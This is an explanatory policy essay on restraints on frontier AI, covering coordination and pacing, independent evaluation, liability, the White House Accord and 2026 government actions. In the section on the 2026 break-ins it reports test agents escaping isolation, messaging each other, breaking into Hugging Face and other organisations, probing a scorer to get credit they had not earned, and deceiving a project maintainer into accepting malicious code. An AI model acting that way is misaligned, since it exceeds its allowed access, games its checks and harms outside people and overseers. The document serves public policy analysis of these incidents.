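# Restraints on frontier AI: coordination, independent evaluation, liability and military limits

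## What a restraint on AI development has to do

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws usually define them by the amount of computation used to train them. Training one takes a great deal of compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply, and few companies can afford it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the best-known frontier developers in the United States, and China has several of its own. These companies increasingly run their models as agents, which work at a task over many steps, using tools and acting on computer systems, sometimes for a day or more with nobody watching. A restraint on frontier AI is anything that makes a developer or user of these models slow down, change course or stop when they would otherwise have carried on.

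The case for restraints rests on a few kinds of harm. People can misuse a model to attack computer networks. In one case that Google's investigators traced, an attacker, probably after money, built a set of AI agents that compromised thousands of login credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). A model could also help someone make and spread a dangerous pathogen. Models can also do damage that nobody asked for, including through loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and cannot readily be stopped. Armed forces can use AI in ways that kill unlawfully, for instance by striking civilians whom the law of war protects.

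### Four tests

Whatever the harm, a restraint has to do four things to prevent it.

1. Someone must notice the danger.
2. Someone must have the authority to stop it.
3. The rule must reach every actor that matters.
4. It must act before the harm.

Aircraft certification usually passes all four. In the United States, no airline may carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design, so the design is checked before it can harm them. The FAA learns of problems from the test results manufacturers must submit and from the serious faults airlines must report once the aircraft is in service. It can ground a whole fleet. Other countries run similar systems, so a manufacturer gains little by moving abroad.

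A restraint can have enough authority and apply to the right company, yet still fail because nobody with the power to act notices the danger in time. The FAA had the authority it needed over Boeing's 737 MAX, and its rules applied to the company. But it left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and key officials did not know how powerful one piece of flight-control software had become. The FAA certified the aircraft in 2017, and two crashes killed 346 people before the agency grounded it in March 2019.

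### Four kinds of restraint, and when each acts

Coordination means that companies or states bind themselves to common limits. Much of the discussion is about pacing, which is deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities grow without stopping development altogether. Coordination can take effect before a training run begins, earlier than any other restraint. But some developers may refuse to sign. Others may sign and cheat, so proposals depend heavily on verification, meaning ways to check that each party is keeping the agreement. A company that pauses alone does not bind its rivals. For example, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error against a reward) on hold after the break-in at Hugging Face described below, even though this significantly hampered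 its research.

Independent evaluation lets outsiders notice problems. Evaluators test a developer's models or check its safety practices, usually before release, and some now work embedded inside the companies. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models to find risks before they reach the public. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it deliberately tests under permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, to learn the most a model can do. An evaluator can stop a release only if a law or contract gives it that power, or if the developer chooses to act on its findings.

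Liability makes a developer answer for harm in court. Under negligence, the injured party must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it took reasonable care. Courts act after the harm, so liability prevents harm only to the extent that companies change their conduct to avoid paying damages. California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Criminal prosecution is also possible, but in the United States prosecutors choose their cases and computer-crime law generally requires intent. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer quoted in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, therefore overstates US law by saying that prosecutors must investigate once a victim files a criminal complaint, and must indict if an offence looks plausible.

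Military limits govern what armed forces may do with AI. They can come from a treaty, a national law, a defence ministry's own policy or the terms on which a company sells its model, and they mostly apply when AI is used. Much of the argument concerns autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. States have debated new rules for these weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so one objecting member can block a rule. Breaches are also unusually hard to notice, because armies keep their operations secret.

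### The break-ins of 2026

An AI agent can do harm during testing, before anyone has decided whether to release it. In 2026, agents from four developers broke into the systems of outside organisations while being tested.

The largest case began with OpenAI testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to break into a target program and bring back a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards, and one of the models was an internal prototype trained to be highly persistent. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but those stuck on the impossible tasks found a way to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later reported that the agents had run code on 41 of the production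 workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and had downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to study what the agents had done. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days on site. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports about 1,200 agents that communicated on the message board and about 700 that went on to join the attack. The agents already had a way to produce the hidden text. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had not earned. OpenAI's scorer did not check whether answers had been earned, and the effort did not improve the agents' results.

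The counts are approximate because the investigators had to use AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. OpenAI also excluded its own investigation and planned fixes from the scope of METR's review, so the account of who noticed what relies largely on what the company said.

By OpenAI's account, it had several chances to stop the tests. In late May, an internal team saw some forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced it to the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI had the authority to end the tests on each of these dates, but the people leading the response in July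 did not yet understand what the messages between agents meant.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, through its own monitoring. Its staff closed the way in and rebuilt the affected machines. On 16 July it announced the attack in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and said it had told law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI began the investigation that led back to Hugging Face only on 19 July, after an internal alert. By then agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI made the connection to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and announced it the next day.

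Hugging Face's clean-up helped end the attack, but the full explanation is not clear. Many agents' runs also cut off early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, about a week after the worst of the intrusion, and halted all training and use of the internal model on 25 July. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from its own investigation.

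The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. It halted its cyber tests on 23 July, the day the review began. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, that the first search had missed.

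All four happened in tests built by one outside firm, Irregular, where a configuration error had left internet access open even though the model had been told it had none. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September it had changed its view, concluding that its models had tended to explain away good evidence that their targets were real and had recklessly continued. One model did stop on its own when it concluded that it was attacking a real system. But when researchers re-ran that episode from various points, the model usually kept attacking, so the stop may have been luck.

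Meta confirmed its own case on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also attributes it to a configuration error. Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, but Google learned of this only when Irregular told it in late July. The public found out in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026). Google says it had no need to disclose the case because the model did no damage and stopped once it recognised the mistake. That may be a fair account of the damage, but nobody outside the companies and authorities involved could question it until the newspaper asked. OpenAI also kept quiet about agents that had hijacked a German-language wiki until reporters made the episode public, according to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity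 incident with early version of Claude*.

The fastest response came from AISI, a government tester. On 28 July its security staff saw unusual data leaving one of its cyber tests, and they ended every run within an hour of the alert. Over the previous three days, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of those actions. In the most serious, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, and the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It admits that the alert came from general security monitoring and that it was not monitoring the test itself in real time.

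According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, the lessons of the Hugging Face case are mostly old ones about isolating code and guarding credentials, and only the attacker's speed and autonomy are new. The tests also ran without the full protections of released products. OpenAI found that its production set-up could cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These are good reasons not to assume from these incidents that ordinary customers will see the same behaviour. They are less reassuring about the developers' own premises, where models run before those protections are in place and a rule that starts at release has no effect.

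### Where opinions divide

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". People disagree about what should follow from it.

One view is that company controls and existing law are enough, and that new limits would mostly help competitors abroad. President Trump rejected limits on AI development in September, saying that he worried more about losing the American lead over China. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for development to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Supporters of a slowdown want common rules, and Anthropic has asked for coordinated, verifiable pacing. Much of the disagreement is about how widely limits would apply, especially whether China would accept them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United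 States wanted to work with China on a narrower measure, a system for disclosing serious AI incidents, as reported in TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*.

Others would give outside evaluators the power to stop a model, because developers have been slow to notice problems and sometimes slow to admit them. Supporters of liability would rather make developers pay for the harm they cause, so that the prospect of paying changes how they build. On military AI, some want a new treaty on autonomous weapons, while others think the existing law of war already covers these weapons, if armies apply it.

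## The view that company controls and existing law are enough

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI czar and now chairs his council of science advisers, put this view bluntly on 13 September 2026. Amodei had just called for the leading companies to slow down together, and Altman had agreed. Sacks told them to go ahead, writing "You guys are the frontier" in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints. He said that if their unreleased models were frightening enough, they could slow down at once, without anyone's permission or a new approval process.

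Sacks also thinks the companies already have good reasons to act responsibly. A company whose product enables a damaging cyberattack faces heavy product-liability claims, and customers avoid models that act unpredictably. He argued that after the Hugging Face break-in, it was good business to trade some power for reliability. On this view, the government's remaining job is to enforce the laws it already has. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possibly unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Ferguson and Trump have both promised to enforce existing law strictly.

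On this view, new rules would slow American companies down and help China. Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI wins." In August Sacks attacked a proposed body that would test and approve models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicting that "China's gonna win if we do this." Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects Sacks's remarks.

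### The regulatory-capture argument

Sacks also suspects the motives of the companies that ask for regulation. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of its own regulator and uses it to keep competitors out. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new trunk airline. The column argues that an audit costs a large company little relative to its income, while a startup may be unable to afford one. Liability grows with what a product does, so it would cost Anthropic more than a small firm. In his September essay, Amodei asks for audits but does not mention product liability.

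Sacks also notes in the column that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both invested early in Anthropic and fund AI safety groups. He describes METR, which Amodei named as the kind of evaluator he would let in, as "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

The complaint about independence is the most serious, because an evaluator that shares backers with the company it checks has a conflict of interest, even if its work is good. The complaint about startups is weaker, because training large models costs so much that a rule applying only above a certain model size exempts nearly every startup. The column names Meta as the competitor most at risk, but it also reports that Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year, enough to pay for many audits.

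A danger can be real even if the people warning about it have a selfish motive. In May 2025, more than a year before the break-ins of 2026, Sacks called loss of control a legitimate worry but objected that the companies were hyping it without evidence.

The law he wants to keep also makes his advice risky to follow. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to agree not to build it. But an agreement between competitors to hold back a product invites an antitrust suit, and Sacks had accused the same companies of wanting to form a cartel. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

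### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, oppose drastic limits on developers for reasons that have little to do with a race against China. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change the world as electricity and the internet did, at the speed at which people and organisations adopt it. Someone has to build products around a new capability, and then companies have to reorganise their work to use them. In slides with the same title, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

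Slow adoption does not protect against misuse, as both men accept, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before using AI. For misuse they rely on a different argument, made in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck. Its methods are widely known, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. Restrictions would therefore delay its spread by a few months at most. For a longer delay, a government would have to license releases and restrict open-weight models, and the same demands would arise with the next technology.

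People who hold this view would put effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and the defence was better patching, safer browsers and rewards for people who reported flaws. Tools that find software flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and they have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. Governments could guard against biological attack by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

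The Hugging Face case gives this argument some support, because the victim's own monitoring caught the intrusion and its staff shut it out. But Hugging Face is a technology company, and the schools and hospitals that worry Kapoor and Narayanan are likely to be worse prepared. Neither of the organisations that Anthropic managed to reach after its own incidents had noticed anything. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that the federal government has done little of what they recommend, and they count auditing and transparency requirements as common ground with people who fear AI more. They think existing law falls short, but that ordinary policymaking would be enough if Congress and the agencies acted. Most of their remedies protect the rest of society from an attack, and do less to stop an agent from misbehaving on its developer's own computers.

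### The White House Accord, layer by layer

The administration's main answer to the break-ins is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX's xAI on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. The accord contains four "layers of controls and audits". It originally had no dates, but the companies agreed dates with the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

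1. **Internal controls.** Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training as well as after release, and ensures that they do not hack into other systems. Each must announce a plan for these controls by 31 December and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027.
2. **An internal checking team.** A separate team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults. The companies must form these teams by 31 December.
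3. **An outside auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work. The companies must hire one by 31 December. They have set no date for the auditor to finish, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and see that the company deals with any problems. The companies "will aim" to have these committees meet by 31 January, in the White House's wording, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes.

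The first layer's promise to monitor models in training covers some of the settings where the break-ins happened. The third layer is looser. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the Accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method. Each company picks its own auditor, who must be in place a month before the company's deadline for finishing the standards for its controls. None of the four layers lets the auditor stop a training run or a release.

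A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Baker Botts finds no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump has called the Accord "morally binding". The company would be embarrassed and might anger a president who has other ways to hurt it. The FTC has long treated broken privacy promises as a deceptive practice, and it could try the same with a broken safety promise. But a promise to "aim" for a meeting is hard to break, and the FTC would also have to show that the promise was likely to mislead consumers in a way that mattered to them.

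The Accord also does not bind anyone who did not sign it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign. The Accord's text acknowledges that turning the four layers into law may eventually make sense.

### The June order and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models

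Four months before the Accord, on 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, a firmer measure that asks developers to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. That alarmed officials who had until then opposed oversight. An earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days for testing, and the companies had wanted 14, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. Sacks had telephoned Trump to warn him that the measure would slow innovation.

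Under Trump's AI executive order, the National Security Agency and two other agencies build a classified benchmark, and a model that scores high enough counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can volunteer to give the agencies access to such a model first. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* explains that the agencies then help choose which "trusted partners" get it next. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created one without a statute.

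Ten days later the government used export controls as another way to take a model off the market. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer.

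The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain hacking-related tasks, and it considered the problem narrow. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known time the United States had used export controls this way. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

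OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. It said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Adam Conner (2026) of the left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system. The think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) contains his full argument. The government now decides what standard a model must meet, who may have it early and when the public may use it, as a licensing office does. A company can refuse the voluntary process, but it has seen what happened to Anthropic. On the right, the Foundation for American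 Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's limited release.

Existing powers can be used quickly. The Commerce Department took two of the world's most capable models away from the public in an evening, which no court or outside evaluator could have done. The delays were much shorter than the years that Sacks fears from a regulator. Anthropic's models were unavailable for less than three weeks, and GPT-5.6 was approved after 12 days.

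But nobody outside the government can tell whether the shutdown prevented any harm, and companies cannot know in advance what would trigger another. The administration reportedly finished the framework for its pre-release reviews in early August but has not published it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy seeking information about the framework. The secrecy matters more because the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court, after the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Conner accepts that the June action may have been legitimate, and the limits on OpenAI, which had no such dispute with the administration, suggest that it was not purely retaliatory. Without published criteria or reasons, though, outsiders cannot tell a fair decision from a vindictive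 one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agrees with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but calls this version of that power arbitrary.

The June shutdown is awkward for both forms of the view. Kapoor and Narayanan regard an intervention as extraordinary if it acts before harm is shown, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The shutdown did all three. Sacks and Trump reject licensing, yet the existing powers they prefer have produced something close to it, without the published rules and appeals that a licensing law would normally include.

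These powers also did not cover internal testing, where the worst incident of the year began. The government cleared GPT-5.6 for public release on 8 July. On 11 July, OpenAI's agents started breaking into Hugging Face from one such test.

### Whether voluntary promises hold

The main objection to relying on companies is that they will drop a promise once a competitor pulls ahead and the promise becomes harder to keep. Sanger (2026) points out in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that the Accord closely echoes pledges President Biden obtained from many of the same firms in 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write those pledges and has since consulted for Anthropic, told Sanger that the people who wrote them knew at the time that pledges would not be enough.

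Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping their pledges. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of these companies may have protections they have good reason not to describe in public, but outsiders can't tell which ones do.

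At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety framework setting out which dangers it would consider intolerable and what it would do as its models approached them. If a company could not keep the risk below its own limit, it would not develop or release the model. Twelve companies had published frameworks by late 2025, when Lily Stelling and colleagues graded them in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. The criteria are strict for a young industry, and the scores measure the documents rather than the companies' conduct.

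Conduct since 2025 has been mixed:

- **Google** released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation only weeks later. In September it extended its framework to cover models that manipulate people or resist being shut down.
- **OpenAI** rewrote its framework in April 2025 so that it may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk.
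- **xAI** missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a finished framework and published one in August. It paid no penalty.
- **Anthropic** applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it had established that the model needed them. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. One of its founders, Jared Kaplan, explained that it made little sense to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

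Anthropic's change in February is the clearest evidence for the objection, because the company had built much of its reputation on the promise it dropped and cited competition as a reason. OpenAI's clause is milder, but it also provides for competitive pressure.

Since January 2026, California law has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But each company writes its own framework, and may weaken it if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. The Trump administration wants federal law to override state rules like these.

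Defenders of company controls can point out that companies sometimes give up money or progress for safety when no law requires it. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public when it could have sold it, and OpenAI paused its largest planned training run. Defenders can also say that a framework ought to change as companies learn, and that the Accord now has dates and an outside auditor. But Anthropic held back a model whose hacking ability was ahead of its competitors', and OpenAI paused after a public disaster. Neither case shows what a company would do if it had fallen behind and nothing had yet gone wrong. Anthropic might not hold back in that position, since its framework since February provides for delay mainly when the company believes that it is leading the race.

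## The view that development must be slowed by common rules

People who want common rules largely accept Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise in February. They think many developers sincerely fear what they are building, but that a company slowing down alone mostly loses its place to a less careful one. So they want the same limit to bind every frontier developer at once.

### Why a worried developer still races

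In this example, two companies, A and B, can each take care or race. The table shows each company's score for every outcome, based on its profits, its influence and its fear of a disaster.

| | B takes care | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B takes care, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by taking care. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and only 1 by taking care. B faces the same payoffs, so each company does better by racing whatever the other does. Both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by taking care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to take care doesn't solve it, because each company still gains a point by breaking its promise.

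Now suppose a regulator takes 2 points from any company that races. Racing against a careful rival now brings 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 for taking care. Racing against a racing rival brings 0, which is less than the 1 for taking care. Both companies therefore take care and get 3, and neither is penalized. Without a penalty, racing brings one extra point whatever the rival does, so any penalty above 1 is enough if the regulator catches every offender. If it catches one offender in ten, the penalty has to be above 10.

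The best-known formal model of such a race is *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each can go faster by skimping on safety, and a disaster becomes more likely the more the winner has skimped. Extra teams and greater hostility between them can both increase the danger. Surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities.

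The model assumes a single race with one winner, whose system is the only one that can cause a disaster. It leaves out governments, penalties and smaller accidents that the teams could learn from. Real companies release one AI system after another and can respond to what their rivals did last time. They have also had smaller accidents before anyone has won.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives the basic idea some support. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more immediate reward, but also a growing risk of up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Fear of falling behind helped drive people to the unsafe choice, as did their opponent's behaviour and their own early choices. But the risk in the game fell only on the player who took it, whereas an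 AI disaster would also hurt people who had no part in the race.

The scores in the table can also be challenged. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing isn't in a country's own interest, because it raises the risk of catastrophe and makes the other side more likely to race. If they are right, 4 is too high a score for racing against a careful rival. If the score were 2.5 instead, a company that trusted its rival to take care would have no reason to race. Good evidence of what rivals were doing would then matter more than heavy penalties.

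### Whether companies may simply agree to slow down

The companies could try to escape the dilemma by signing a contract with each other, but competition law makes that risky. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually rule an agreement between competitors to limit output illegal without asking whether it did any harm. Courts are less familiar with pacts to slow research, so they might examine the effects of such a pact before deciding whether it is legal.

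Safety would be a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, supposedly because low bids led to unsafe structures. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses. European Union law expressly covers agreements that limit "technical development", though it exempts some that benefit consumers.

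Competition law allows a company to slow down by itself. Competitors can generally work together on technical safety standards, provided they don't use them to shut out rivals, and they can jointly ask Congress for a law. If Congress passes one, obeying it is not a conspiracy. Competition law is therefore a much greater obstacle to a private pact than to a common rule that the government imposes.

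The government could also protect a pact between the companies from antitrust law. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei has suggested the government host the companies' discussions and grant limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out certain government-sponsored voluntary agreements for national defence. A simpler option would be for the Justice Department to state in a letter that it did not plan to sue, but private plaintiffs still could. None of these measures would bind a company that refused to join the pact.

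### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, but they do not yet ask anyone to slow down.

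OpenAI backed the letter as a company. In a statement reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Altman said on a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

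Fist and Khan (2026), of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examined the three claims behind the letter.

- **The companies are close to fully automating AI research.** Fist and Khan find real support for rapid progress in this direction. They are less sure that it is speeding up AI as a whole. Anthropic's own measurements showed a faster trend starting with its Mythos models, while the independent research group Epoch AI had found no speed-up as of August.
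- **Automating the research would be seriously dangerous.** They find this plausible but hard to measure. New ways to attack might arrive faster than defences, companies might lose control of their models, and one company might gain far too much power.
- **Being able to pace development is a good response.** They say this depends on what pacing means, since the letter is vague enough to cover many policies.

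The evidence for acceleration has since grown. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

Fist and Khan would slow development only under certain conditions. The government would first identify which kinds of automated research could be severely dangerous and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move computers and staff into safety research or into spreading the AI that already exists. Progress could still be much faster than today. Meanwhile, they recommend 23 preparatory measures, including at least $84 million a year for the federal government's AI testing centre. They worry that an unprepared government would respond to a crisis with a cruder measure, such as a broad ban on data centres.

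The proposal's caution makes it easier to accept, but the hardest decision, where to set the thresholds, hasn't been made. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knows what pacing would involve. This lets supporters promise benefits that no actual rule would deliver and opponents attack rules that nobody has proposed.

### Amodei's two essays

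In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, behaving just as badly, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

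He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, which means making models behave as intended. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these problems from them.

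The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), appeared on 30 November and outlines a law. It would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language summary, sets out all five of its principles:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess its safeguards each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release. It would also have to report serious incidents publicly.
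2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside bodies that they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable, under a defined procedure.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give them roughly the access of an employee.
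4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** An agency would set capability thresholds. A company could not train or deploy a model beyond them unless its safety and security had improved to match. Amodei gives no values for the thresholds.

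The first two principles would cover internal testing, which the government's June order did not cover. The second principle's defined procedure is meant to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions, which is roughly how the shutdown of Anthropic's own models that month looked to outsiders. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and says that a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm it carelessly causes.

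Anthropic has taken some steps on its own. When a model advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it to make later models more capable. It has also delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that it let the company move staff into safety work. He also says that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

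Outsiders cannot easily check this. The blog Tech Trenches points out in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. The company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing for a public share offering. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the blog's author believes something did move. Embedded evaluators could confirm the dates if Anthropic showed them its plans.

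### What a waiting period would do

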